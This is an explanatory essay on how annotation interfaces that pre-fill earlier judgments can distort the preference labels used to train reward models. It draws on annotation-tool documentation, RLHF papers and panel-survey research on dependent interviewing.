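# Carry-forward defaults in annotation interfaces and their effect on preference data for reward models

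## Preference labels and the answers an interface can carry forward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly large language models, on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers pay annotators to make these judgments. A preference label is one recorded judgment, either that one response is better than another or a score that implies such a comparison. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on many of these labels so that it can give any response a numerical score. They use these scores to train the original model further.

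A carry-forward default fills an annotation form with an earlier judgment, which becomes the new label if the annotator submits the form unchanged. This saves work when the earlier judgment still fits, but it puts a wrong label into the data when the judgment doesn't fit and nobody notices. How often each of these happens in preference labelling is largely unknown. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned annotators of language-model outputs to forms with and without such a default. The closest evidence comes from panel surveys that remind people of their earlier answers, a practice called dependent interviewing, and from experiments with pre-filled labels in other annotation tasks, so any conclusions drawn from it about RLHF are inferences.

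### How annotators make a preference label

Annotators usually see a prompt and two responses, and mark the better response. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that people are asked to compare answers because they can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. The label is relative, so even if both responses are wrong, the annotator still picks the one that is less wrong.

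Most forms collect a little more than "A" or "B". On a five-point scale, the annotator can mark either answer as better or much better, or mark a tie. An eight-point scale has no midpoint, so it rules out ties. Much of this detail never reaches the reward model. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early RLHF work collected ratings on an eight-point scale, then reduced each one to a binary choice before training.

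Developers can also ask for a rating of each response on its own, say from 1 to 5, and build comparisons from the ratings. UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, paired the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. In conversations with several turns, an annotator may choose between two responses at every turn, and the conversation normally continues from the chosen response. The earlier choice affects what the annotator reads next, although the next form can still open with no answer filled in.

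### How a reward model learns from the labels

The standard link between labels and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write r_A and r_B for the scores that the reward model gives to responses A and B. The model's predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

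Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A about 73 times in 100. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50 times in 100. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores doesn't change it.

Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become more probable under the formula. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 for a label for A and 1.31 for a label for B. A label for A widens the gap between the scores with a strength of 0.27 (one minus 0.73), while a label for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. The label that disagrees with the model's current prediction therefore moves the gap almost three times as far as the one that agrees with it.

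Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used this formula to train eight open reward models, and they describe it as still the dominant choice in open work on reward models. Each comparison consists of a conversation, the chosen response and the rejected response. These three items do not show whether an annotator made the choice after five minutes' thought or left an answer that was already selected when the form opened.

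### What counts as a carry-forward default

A carry-forward default is an earlier judgment that the form shows as the current answer and records unless the annotator changes it. The natural comparison is with the blank-form answer, the one the same annotator would have given if the form had shown no earlier judgment. When the two agree, the default does no harm and probably saves a few seconds.

A slider's starting position and an annotator's memory can both influence answers, but neither is a carry-forward default. An annotator may well submit the midpoint if a slider opens there, which can distort the data, but that value does not come from an earlier judgment. Memory does involve earlier judgments, but the interface does not display them. An annotator who has just given three responses a 4 may drift towards another 4 even on an empty form. The designer cannot switch memory off, and it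 affects answers on forms with and without a default, so comparing the two measures the effect of the display on top of any effect of memory.

A saved draft restores an annotator's unfinished answer to the same item, for instance after a lost connection. As long as the item is unchanged, the draft is part of the annotator's current judgment. If the system has replaced one of the responses with a newer version in the meantime, the restored draft becomes a carry-forward default, even though the form may look the same.

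In a milder design, the form shows the earlier judgment next to an empty answer field. The annotator may lean towards that judgment but has to enter an answer, so the earlier judgment cannot become the label through inaction.

The meaning of an untouched answer depends on what the form carries forward. In the simplest case, it carries forward a position on the screen. If the last answer was "left" and the next form opens with "left" selected, that default has no connection with either of the new responses. Reopening an old pair can be just as misleading. Many systems shuffle the two responses to avoid favouring one position, and a form that stores "left" instead of the identity of the winning response will select the losing response if the shuffle reverses their order.

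A score carried forward from one response to the next describes the quality of the earlier response. Suppose a response gets a 4 and the form for the next response to the same prompt opens at 4. If the annotator leaves it, the two responses tie, and a developer who builds pairs from unequal ratings gets no comparison from them. A carried-forward rank affects more comparisons. A ranking of four responses implies six pairwise preferences, and each response takes part in three. If a new response inherits the rank of the one it replaced, three preferences rest on a judgment of the old text.

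The last kind is a verdict on an earlier version of the same response. It seems the most reasonable to carry forward, since a light edit often leaves a response's merits unchanged. Preference labelling offers many opportunities to do this. Lambert describes contracts under which vendors deliver labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. Developers want the responses to come from the current family of models, so that the labels match what the model in training writes. When the same prompts return with responses from a newer model, the earlier verdicts are available, and a designer might well pre-fill them. This is a conjecture about where such defaults would arise, since vendors and their customers publish little about their forms.

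The carried judgment can come from the annotator, a colleague or a model. A pre-annotation is a label that a model or another person proposes and the annotator then accepts or corrects. The source affects how independent the new label is. When annotators leave their own earlier choice unchanged, it adds no second opinion, but a colleague's choice left unchanged looks in the data like agreement between two people.

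### What existing tools fill in

The documentation for several widely available annotation tools describes such defaults, but it varies in how precisely it covers the most important case, in which the annotator changes nothing.

Argilla is a tool for labelling text data. Its *Annotate a Feedback Dataset*, a guide to an older version, describes a suggestion as a pre-filled response with a small icon beside it. If the annotator submits the suggestion unchanged, the tool saves it as the annotator's own response. The annotator must still choose to submit, and a skipped record stays in the queue of pending items. But the Enter key submits the form, so when every question on a record has a suggestion, one keystroke appears to be enough to save them all as responses.

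Argilla's *Annotate your dataset*, a later guide, still describes this behaviour and identifies the suggestions as model predictions. The person running the project can display the model's confidence next to the suggested label and move suggested labels to the top of the list. Both options make the default more prominent. According to Argilla's *Work with suggestions and responses*, each question takes one suggestion, which is meant to make annotation faster. The question types include ratings and rankings, so the tool can pre-fill the answers from which developers derive preference labels. This does not establish whether any team has used it that way for a published reward model.

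According to HumanSignal's *Import pre-annotated data into Label Studio*, imported predictions in its Label Studio tool are read-only, but the tool copies them into each new annotation if the project's owner turns on the setting that shows predictions to annotators. HumanSignal does not specify there what is recorded when an annotator submits without making changes. The copied prediction probably stays, since it is already in the annotation. The original prediction remains in the file with the name of the model version, so a team could later compare it with the submitted annotation.

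HumanSignal's *Prediction Feature vs Data Validation* lists previous labelling runs, as well as models, as possible sources of predictions. A project can therefore show annotators their own or their colleagues' previous answers. It can also hold predictions from more than one model. In one of HumanSignal's example files, one model labels "Easter" as a date and another labels it as a location in the same sentence. An annotator's default for that word depends on which prediction they start from.

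AWS's *Label verification and adjustment* describes two kinds of job in Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth. In an adjustment job, annotators edit earlier labels. In a verification job, they can record whether earlier labels are correct, or rate their quality, but cannot change them. Only the adjustment job has the structure of a carry-forward default, because annotators in a verification job have to answer a new question about the old label.

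The creator of an adjustment job ticks a box to display the existing labels, and AWS suggests using the instructions to explain what the previous annotators had to do. This documentation also doesn't cover the case where an annotator submits the existing labels unchanged. Jobs created through the API must store their results under a different name from the original labels, so the earlier judgment should remain available for comparison. The built-in adjustment tasks cover images, video and 3D point clouds, but not preference labels, and AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026.

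Video labelling provides a pure example of a carry-forward default. The data company iMerit offers a tool for labelling recordings from several sensors, in which an attribute, such as the state of the scene, can describe a whole frame. According to iMerit's *Frame Level Attribute Propagation*, the value of a time-varying attribute spreads through the entire sequence by default. When an annotator changes the value at some frame, the new value applies to every later frame. If the annotator does nothing at a frame, the tool records that nothing has changed there. An annotator who enters one value at the start of a 300-frame sequence and another halfway through has made two decisions and produced 300 labels. iMerit also offers a manual mode, in which the annotator sets every frame separately, but recommends propagation because it saves time.

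The video tool CVAT carries object positions forward in a related way. In its *Track mode*, an annotator draws a rectangle around an object, and the tool continues it on the following frames. The annotator corrects it at selected keyframes, and the tool calculates the positions in between. In the worked example, the annotator jumps 30 frames ahead and moves the rectangle, which then shifts on all the frames from 2270 to 2300. This mixes carrying with interpolation, because a later correction also revises the frames before it. For attributes, CVAT's *Vocabulary* distinguishes those that cannot change between frames, such as a car's colour, from those that an annotator can change on any frame, such as pose. This distinction determines when a change is possible, but it does not by itself establish, as iMerit's documentation does, that the last value stands until someone changes it.

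In Prodigy, another labelling tool, the default on the review screen comes from a group of annotators. A respondent in *Review recipe*, a thread on the tool's support forum, explained that the screen should pre-select the answer most annotators agree on, or the first answer if there is no majority. According to a second thread with the same title, the reviewer can see the competing versions below the pre-selected answer. A reviewer who changes nothing would therefore confirm that default.

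### Carried judgments in preference learning

None of these tools is only for preference labels, and most of the documented defaults apply to objects in images or words in a text. Two projects come closer to the data used to train reward models.

The first concerns agents acting in a simulated house. Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people give an agent instructions, such as to put a toilet roll in the bath. Annotators then watched recordings of these five-minute episodes. The researchers found whole episodes too different to compare well, so they asked the annotators to compare moments within one episode. An annotator placed a positive mark where the agent completed an instruction or came closer to doing so, and a negative mark where it made a clear mistake or did something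 irrelevant. The researchers collected about 5.1 million marks over 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode.

The researchers adapted the Bradley-Terry formula to this and called the result an inter-temporal model. The reward model assigns a utility to everything that has happened up to a given moment. For any two moments in an episode, training looks at the marks between them:

- If all the marks are positive, training pushes the later utility above the earlier one.
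- If all are negative, it pushes the later utility below the earlier one.
- If the signs are mixed, it ignores the pair.
- If there are no marks, it penalises the square of the difference between the two utilities, which draws them together.

The last rule appears in the pseudocode in the paper's appendix; the formula in the main text covers only the marked pairs. The rule treats the absence of a mark as evidence that the agent's situation stayed the same. Suppose the reward model assigns a utility of 2.0 to one moment and 2.6 to a later one, with no mark in between. The penalty is the squared difference, 0.36, times a constant that the researchers chose, and training shrinks the gap. An annotator who missed a change leaves the same record as one who saw no change, so both have the same effect on training.

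Here the training rule carries earlier judgments forward. The screen never shows them as the current answer, so this is not strictly a carry-forward default. The result for the reward model is still close to what iMerit's propagation produces, since in both cases the last recorded state persists until somebody acts. Abramson and colleagues chose this design to spare annotators from judging every instant, and the agents they trained with it succeeded more often than agents trained only to imitate people. They did not test what happens when annotators overlook changes, but they warn that failing to score intermediate progress correctly could produce short-sighted agents.

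The second project is the Skywork pipeline, in which models do much of the labelling. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, each with one response already marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Language models first wrote a description of each pair, covering its task category, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, what a good response should offer, and a guideline for judging it. For pairs sent to people, annotators checked and edited these descriptions and gave the final judgment. They could consult search engines and language models but could not leave the labelling entirely to a model. Fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human checking.

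The descriptions are pre-annotations, although they concern the criteria for a preference and not the preference itself. To measure their quality, annotators marked each proposed label as correct or incorrect for 500 random items. They accepted 96.2% of the task categories and 87.4% of the judgments about objectivity. Because the annotators saw each label while checking it, a procedure called dependent verification, these percentages measure how often people accepted a model's proposals. They might have chosen the same labels less often on a blank form.

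To save time, the team had language models check pairs labeled "objective" in advance and judge each response correct or incorrect. The annotator would "in general" still read the response but no longer had to question a model about it. Liu and colleagues do not explain how the annotation screen presented the verdict. If the screen preselected the matching preference, that was a carry-forward default with a model as its source. A verdict that only appeared beside an empty form could have influenced annotators, but they would still have had to enter the preference themselves.

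The same paper compares labels made with and without such help. Annotators without language-model tools relabelled pairs from the human-checked set and agreed with the original labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. A combination of models and human curation reached 87% and 77%. But the original annotators had also been free to consult language models, so some of the extra agreement may come from shared tools, and the figures cannot separate that from a gain in accuracy. The paper also did not test pre-filled answers as a separate condition.

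No annotator takes part in the second, much larger stage of the pipeline. Pairs on which the current reward model is sufficiently confident keep their existing labels, and models are used to keep or reverse the labels on others.

### How much published datasets disclose

It is hard to establish how common any of this is in the data behind well-known models because, as Lambert writes, no open model as of 2026 has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets released for models are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science" and says that the effects of small interface changes have been little studied.

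In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) reviewed earlier RLHF work on summaries and found "little to no discussion" of why the interfaces looked as they did. Two founding papers, one from OpenAI on summaries and one from Anthropic on assistants, do include pictures of their forms. These pictures show the layout, but they may not show whether a form opens empty on the second item or what the system stores when an annotator submits without touching a field.

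An experiment by Gooding and colleagues gives some reason to think that interfaces may affect preference labels, although it did not involve defaults. Six trained annotators judged summaries of 500 documents in a familiar interface and of another 500 in a new one. Average agreement between annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.59 in the old interface and 0.46 in the new. The drop cannot be attributed to the interface alone, because the old form asked for the single best summary and the new one for a ranking of the best few, and the annotators had six months' practice with the old form. Gooding and colleagues also logged how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting, and found that these changes were related to how well annotators agreed. If a preference dataset included such a log, along with the answer each form opened with, outsiders could see which labels annotators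 had entered and which they had left in place.

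## Stale, anchored and under-updated labels: three different errors

Carrying labels forward can cause three kinds of error. A stale label fitted an earlier item or version but does not fit the present one, and the annotator left it in place. An anchored label is a fresh judgment that falls closer to the earlier label than it would have if the annotator had started with an empty form. A series of labels is under-updated when it contains fewer or smaller changes than actually occurred.

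A default has changed a label if the annotator would have given a different answer on a blank form. Nobody can observe that answer directly once the annotator has seen the default. A developer can still estimate how often the two answers differ by randomly giving some annotators a blank form and comparing their labels with those of annotators who saw the default.

### The definitions applied to cases

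Suppose an annotator preferred response A to response B last week, and the developer has since corrected a spelling mistake in B. The form opens with A already selected, and the annotator submits it unchanged. The annotator would have chosen A again on an empty form, so the label is carried forward but not stale. The share of untouched defaults in a dataset is therefore an upper limit on the share of stale labels, not an error rate.

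Suppose the form opens with a score of 5 and the annotator lowers it to 4, but would have given a 2 on a blank form. The 4 is an anchored label, and a search for untouched fields would miss it because the annotator changed the value. The series also under-updates, since it records a fall of one point instead of three.

If the 4 becomes the next default, the error lasts longer. Suppose the annotator always moves a third of the way from the default to the blank-form answer, and the next two responses also deserve a 2. Those responses would get about 3.3 and 2.9, so the scores approach 2 only gradually.

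Anchoring is harder to see in a choice between two responses because there is no halfway point. An annotator who rereads both responses and is drawn back to the old choice leaves the same label as one who keeps it without reading either.

If the responses are shuffled after a label of "left" is stored, the label can end up selecting the losing response. It is then stale, even though neither the texts nor the annotator's opinion has changed. The series under-updates if change is counted by position, because the right answer moved from left to right and the label did not. But the annotator still prefers the same response, so counting by response shows a reversal in the dataset where the preference was constant. Anyone measuring change in such data has to convert positions into responses first.

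### Spurious change and spurious stability

Answers collected on a blank form each time exaggerate change, so they are not a true history, and the default is not necessarily to blame when carried-forward answers show less change. As Jäckle and Eckman (2016) explain in *Is that still the same?*, the difference between two answers to a repeated question includes any change in the person's errors as well as any real change. Unless the same error recurs each time, the survey records too much change, and the excess is called spurious change.

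Spurious stability occurs when a record shows no change although something did change. Eggs and Jäckle (2015), in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, describe the concern that reminding people of earlier answers merely replaces spurious change with spurious stability. Pankowska, Bakker and colleagues (2021), in *Dependent Interviewing*, add the possibility that nothing has changed but the earlier answer was wrong, so a person who confirms it copies the mistake into the new record. The series then correctly shows no change but contains the wrong value. This is as harmful to preference data as a missed change, because a reward model learns from the labels and not from the differences between them.

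The two faults can be impossible to tell apart without outside information. *Dependent Interviewing* (Jäckle, 2006) discusses a British experiment that reminded people of their previous earnings, asked whether they were still the same, and then asked for the current amount. Some people's two answers conflicted. The reminder might have led them to say their earnings hadn't changed when they had, or they might have misreported the current amount, which made it look like a change.

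### Whether a preference has a right answer

A preference between two chatbot replies can't be checked against administrative records, as a household's receipt of a benefit in March can. One might therefore object that calling a carried preference "wrong" has no clear meaning.

Some evidence supports the objection. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations do not reflect a settled preference. They examined PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for model responses, and found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same annotator had scored. In 136 of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

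Forty-four of the inconsistent cases involved an identical prompt and response. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of them as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no underlying opinion, and 14 as preferences the annotator had constructed on the spot. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions do not show how common each type is in ordinary labelling. They accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response reflect stable preferences.

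*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measures this more directly. Ten participants compared pairs of responses to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but answers given on a blank form are clearly noisy.

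Because of this noise, a label that differs from a single blank-form answer may not be wrong. The comparison still works if it uses how often the annotator would choose each answer on a blank form. Suppose an annotator would choose A 75% of the time on a blank form. Neither A nor B is then a mistake on a given occasion. But if the same annotator chooses A 90% of the time when the form opens at A, and 55% of the time when it opens at B, the default is influencing the answers.

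Economists face the same difficulty when choices depend on how an option is presented. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that, under certain assumptions, one can recover the preferences of people who choose consistently across presentations. Similarly, an annotator who picks A whichever answer the form preselects probably prefers A. An answer that changes to match the default mostly reflects the form's design.

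A second standard is the annotator's considered judgment, meaning what the same person would conclude after reading both responses carefully, checking the facts and applying the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference that help identify this judgment: it is stable over time, survives rewording of the question, fits the person's related attitudes and predicts what they choose.

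The two standards, the blank-form answer and the considered judgment, can give different results. Suppose an annotator checked a date in response A last week, found it wrong and chose B. Today the annotator is in a hurry and would pick A on a blank form because it reads better. But the form opens with B selected, and the annotator leaves it. The default has distorted the label if we compare it with the blank-form answer, even though it kept the label in line with the annotator's considered judgment.

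| Case | Against the blank-form answer | Against the considered judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict kept after a trivial edit | No error | No error if the first verdict was sound |
| "Left" kept after the sides were switched | Stale | Stale if the preference was sound |
| Score moved from 5 to 4, blank-form answer 2 | Anchored | Error unless careful reading would also give a 4 |
| Careful verdict kept where a hasty fresh answer would differ | Counts as an error | No error |
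| Score carried over for a reply the annotator has no opinion on | Visible only as a shift in frequencies | No right answer to miss |

The choice of standard matters most for under-updating. Compared with a series of answers given on blank forms, labels from a default that only removes spurious change will look under-updated. If the standard is the annotator's considered judgment, a series is under-updated only if it omits or understates changes the annotator would endorse on reflection.

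The form may influence even an annotator's considered judgments. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers secretly reversed people's choices between faces, and the reversed preferences carried over into later choices. If a displayed verdict works the same way, an annotator might come to believe it, and comparing it with their later opinions would not expose the error.

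### A model of how errors carry over

A simple model shows how these errors build up over a series of items. Suppose each item has two possible labels, one of which is right by the standard of considered judgment, and each form opens with the label given to the previous item. The right label changes from one item to the next with probability q. An annotator corrects a wrong default with probability h and never changes a right one.

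Let e be the share of labels that are wrong once the series has run for a while. The next default is wrong in either of two situations:

- The previous label was right and the right answer has changed, which happens with probability (1 − e)q.
- The previous label was wrong and the right answer has stayed the same, which happens with probability e(1 − q).

If the previous label was wrong and the answer has changed, the default is now right by luck, since there are only two options. Adding the two probabilities gives q + e(1 − 2q) as the chance of a wrong default. Annotators miss a share 1 − h of these, so

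e = (1 − h)[q + e(1 − 2q)], which gives e = (1 − h)q / [1 − (1 − h)(1 − 2q)].

If q = 0.2, the right answer changes on one item in five. An example value for h is 0.357, the share of people in a German panel survey who contradicted a false reminder, according to Eggs and Jäckle. Using it here assumes that a figure about welfare benefits applies to annotators. With these values, the formula gives an error rate of about 21%.

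Most of that error builds up within the first few items. If the first label is right, about 13% of labels are wrong at the second item, 18% at the third and 20% at the fourth. The rate then levels off because annotators correct old mistakes about as fast as new ones appear. Jäckle raised the same issue for surveys, where an earnings figure may carry over through several interviews if the respondent keeps saying that nothing has changed.

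The series also records too little change. A wrong default appears on about 32.6% of items, and annotators correct 35.7% of those, so the recorded label changes on 11.6% of items instead of 20%. In about half of these cases, the annotator is correcting an old mistake on an item where the right answer has not changed. Annotators record a real change when it happens on only 5.6% of items.

Separate answers have the opposite problem of overstating change. Suppose annotators with an empty form give the wrong answer 15% of the time, independently on each item. When the right answer has not changed, two labels agree only if both are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. Recorded change is therefore 0.2 × 0.745 + 0.8 × 0.255, or about 35%. The empty form produces more accurate labels in this example, with 15% wrong instead of 21%, but it overstates the real 20% rate of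 change by about 15 percentage points.

The assumed 15% error rate is close to the rate implied by repeated judgments of clear preferences. At 15%, people would agree with themselves 74.5% of the time, and participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did so in 73.9% of the pairs where they had called one response much better. Their overall self-agreement of 68% corresponds to an error rate of 20%. That may be somewhat high for a forced choice, because switching from a preference to "about the same" also counted as disagreement.

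### When a default beats an empty form

Call the error rate of separate answers s. Setting e equal to s and solving for h gives the break-even point:

h = q(1 − 2s) / [q + s(1 − 2q)].

Above this value the default produces fewer wrong labels than the empty form, and below it more. The table uses s = 0.15 throughout.

| How often the right answer changes (q) | Wrong labels with the default, h = 0.357 | Change recorded with the default | Change recorded by separate answers | Break-even h |
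|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.6% | 4.2% | 28% | 0.19 |
| 20% | 21% | 11.6% | 35% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 32% | 18% | 50% | 0.70 |

When the right answer seldom changes, annotators can miss most wrong defaults and still be more accurate than they would be with an empty form. The top row might apply to a verdict carried over to a lightly edited response. The bottom row applies to "left" carried over to an unrelated pair. There the default is no better than chance, and annotators would need to catch 70% of the wrong defaults to be as accurate as they would be with an empty form.

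The default compares better when separate answers are noisier. With s = 0.20, the break-even point at q = 0.2 falls from 0.48 to about 0.38, barely above the detection rate in the example. A default may therefore suit hard comparisons better than easy ones. This assumes that annotators catch wrong defaults equally often in both, which is doubtful.

Carroll, Choi and colleagues reached a similar result for retirement saving in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009). In their model, requiring employees to choose, with no default, works best when people tend to procrastinate and their needs differ widely, while financial illiteracy favours automatic enrolment. In annotation, these conditions correspond to a low h, a high q and a high error rate on the empty form. The analogy is loose because employees choose for themselves, while annotators judge for somebody else.

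The detection rate matters most here but has the least direct evidence. Wu's results suggest that it may be low. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices, but on 200 trials the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants detected the switch in only 9% of these trials. With h = 0.09, the model gives error rates of 40% at q = 0.2 and 25% at q = 0.05, both higher than the empty form's.

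However, Wu's experiment did not test a carry-forward default. Participants were told the false choice as a fact, could not see the other response, and were asked to justify the choice rather than correct it. An annotator who can see both responses and knows the selected answer needs checking is more likely to notice a mistake.

### What the model leaves out

The result depends heavily on the assumption that annotators never change a correct default to a wrong answer. In Eggs and Jäckle's survey, 6 of the 74 households whose reminder was correct disputed it. If annotators changed correct defaults at that rate, about 8%, the error rate at q = 0.05 would rise from 7.6% to 22%. The default's advantage in that row disappears once annotators change about 4% of correct answers. The survey figure is probably too high for this purpose, because the reminder contradicted what those households had said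 a year earlier. Annotators who see their own correct verdict have less reason to dispute it.

The comparison also assumes that errors in separate answers are independent, which may not be true. In the Dutch Labour Force Survey, Pankowska and colleagues estimated that people who had wrongly reported a temporary contract repeated the error at the next interview with a probability above 0.99 if their situation had not changed, even without a reminder. An annotator who always mistakes length for quality would behave similarly. If errors persisted completely, separate answers would still be wrong 15% of the time, but they would record the true 20% change rather than 35%.

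In practice, q and h will vary from item to item. A new model version may change the right answer for many items at once, and annotators probably notice a response that has become nonsense more often than one that has become slightly worse. The two-answer model also cannot represent ties, or a score that an annotator lowers from 5 to 4 when it should be 2. On a scale with more points, a second change is less likely to make a wrong label right by chance.

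Finally, the model weights every wrong label equally and does not include the time saved. A team that labels twice as fast with a default could use the saved time to have a second annotator label each pair, but this helps only if the second annotator starts from an empty form.

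## What panel surveys found when they reminded people of earlier answers

In a panel survey, researchers interview the same people repeatedly, often once a year, to measure how their jobs, incomes or benefits change. Researchers began reminding people of their earlier answers mainly to reduce the false changes that appear when interviewers ask each question as if for the first time.

An early example comes from a Swedish labour force survey, where most recorded changes of occupation were coding errors. Coders read people's descriptions of their jobs and gave each one a number from a standard list, but they classified the same kind of work differently on different occasions. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, reports that a 1965 study by Olofsson found only 40% of recorded changes between major occupation groups to be real, and only 30% with a finer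 classification.

Even a modest error rate can produce more false changes of occupation than real ones. Lyberg gives an error rate of almost 8% for occupation coding in Sweden's 1975 census. Suppose coders make mistakes at that rate in each of two interviews, and 10% of people really change occupation in between. About 15% of the people who didn't change will have at least one wrong code, and nearly all of them will appear to have changed occupation. That is about 14% of everyone in the survey, compared with the 10% who really changed.

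Coders resemble annotators more closely than survey respondents do, because they judge a text against written instructions. They are also inconsistent with their own earlier codes. Lyberg describes tests in which coders classified the same census forms twice, one group after a three-week gap, and notes that a coder's two attempts can differ on more than 10% of items. Even the experts whose codes served as the "true" ones for checking the 1970 census varied considerably.

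### The seam effect

People's memories add to the problem. Some surveys interview people every few months and ask about each month since the last interview. Conrad, Rips and Fricker (2009), in *Seam Effects in Quantitative Responses*, give the example of someone who reports on January to March in one interview and April to June in the next. Recorded change is much larger between March and April than between other neighbouring months, because the answers for those two months come from different interviews. Researchers call this the seam effect. It is almost certainly an error, since people's benefits, for example, have no reason to start and stop mainly where one interview's reporting period ends and the next begins.

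According to *Use of Dependent Interviewing Procedures to Improve Data Quality*, a US Census Bureau paper, the effect combines two errors, with people reporting too little change within an interview and too much between interviews. The first error arises partly because people give one answer for the whole period. In earlier experiments by Rips, Conrad and Fricker, people gave the same answer for every week 12% to 35% of the time, although the correct answer always changed at some point.

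Nobody had reminded these people of an earlier interview, but they could repeat what they had said a moment before, and the order of the questions made this easier or harder. In a later experiment by Conrad and colleagues, people who answered all the questions on one topic in a row gave constant answers for 49% of the items that had changed, compared with 19% when the questions came week by week, with the topics mixed. Annotators who score many similar responses in a row on empty forms might also adjust their scores too little, so their answers could show too little change within a session and too much between sessions.

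### Carrying occupation codes forward

The US Current Population Survey, a large monthly household survey, began using reminders in its occupation questions in 1994. It interviews people for four consecutive months, then for another four after an eight-month break. Before 1994, people described their jobs every month, and coders classified each description without reference to the last one. Since then, in all but the first and fifth interviews, interviewers have asked whether the person's employer or work activities have changed. If neither has, the survey keeps the previous month's code. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reminders reduce the burden on respondents and interviewers and make the data more consistent from month to month.

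Reminding people of their earlier answers is close to a carry-forward default, and it suits a characteristic that seldom changes, such as occupation. In *Occupational and Job Mobility in the US*, Moscarini and Thomsson (2007) found that about 3.5% of men employed in two consecutive months reported a different detailed occupation in the second month.

Carrillo-Tudela, Darougheh and Visschers (2025), in *Confused about Careers?*, used the 1994 redesign to estimate how much recorded mobility comes from coding errors. Correcting for these errors reduced the estimated share of workers who change detailed occupation each year from 45% to about 20%. Among people who had changed employer, the share fell less, from over 60% to around 50%. These errors persist in current data because coders still classify jobs afresh when someone reports a new employer and after the eight-month break.

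Their method estimates an error rate although nobody knows the workers' true occupations. In a simplified version, they suppose that each code is wrong with probability γ. Someone who has not changed occupation will then appear to have moved if either of two separate codes is wrong, which happens with a probability of about 2γ. Let f_I be the share of people recorded as moving when everyone describes their job anew, and f_D the share when only some do. If π is the share who still describe their jobs anew, the reminders remove false moves for everyone else:

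f_I − f_D = 2γ(1 − π), which gives γ = (f_I − f_D) / [2(1 − π)].

If recorded mobility falls from 28% to 11.8% and 19% of people still give a new description of their job, the formula gives an error rate of 10%, which implies that 10% of people really changed occupation. Recorded mobility is still slightly too high with the reminders because some people change employer but not occupation, and coders may then give the same occupation a different code.

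The method assumes that everyone who changes occupation reports new work activities when asked. If some people wrongly say that nothing has changed when reminded of their earlier answers, their real moves go unrecorded. The formula then counts those moves as coding errors and overestimates how much of the original mobility was false.

Carrying codes forward also preserves mistakes. Carrillo-Tudela and colleagues point out that a wrong code stays in place until the worker reports a new employer or new activities, or until that run of interviews ends. The worker has little chance to correct it because the interviewer asks whether the job has changed, not whether the code is right.

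### Reminders before and after the answer

In survey research, a "preload" is an earlier answer that a program inserts into a new question. *The Impact of Dependent Interviewing Wording and Survey Factors on Reporting* (Al Baghal, 2016) explains that interviewers can use the preload in two ways.

In proactive dependent interviewing, the interviewer reminds the person of their earlier answer before they answer again. The interviewer might mention that the person described their health as "good" last time and ask, "Is that still the case?" In reactive dependent interviewing, the person answers without a reminder, and the interviewer checks with them if the program finds that the new answer differs from the old one. In Al Baghal's example, someone who reported having a checking account last time does not mention one now, so the interviewer refers to the earlier answer and asks, "Have we missed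 it?"

A carry-forward default resembles a proactive reminder, since annotators see the earlier judgment before they make a new one. It may be harder to resist, because a survey respondent must at least say "yes" to keep the old answer, while an annotator may only need to submit the form. A reactive design would start with an empty form, record the new answer before showing the earlier one, and then ask about any difference.

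### What people did with false reminders

A mistake in PASS, a German panel survey of benefit recipients and a sample of the general population, provides unusually direct evidence of how people respond to a wrong preload. Before the fourth round of interviews, a processing error marked 393 households as having received a means-tested benefit at the time of their last interview, although all of them had said then that the payments had ended. Eggs and Jäckle examined what happened when interviewers repeated this false information to the heads of the households.

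The question presupposed that the reminder was true. Interviewers stated that the household had been receiving the benefit at the last interview, then asked until when it had continued. To correct the mistake, respondents had to object to the question, and only 30.1% did. Another 46.8% said the payments had ended at some point since that interview, 17.8% said they were still continuing, and 5.3% said the payments had stopped and started again.

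Some of these people were right to accept the reminder. Eggs and Jäckle linked 354 of the households to official benefit records and found that 74 had been receiving the benefit, despite what they had said at the time. For the other 280, the reminder was false, and 64.3% of them did not contradict it.

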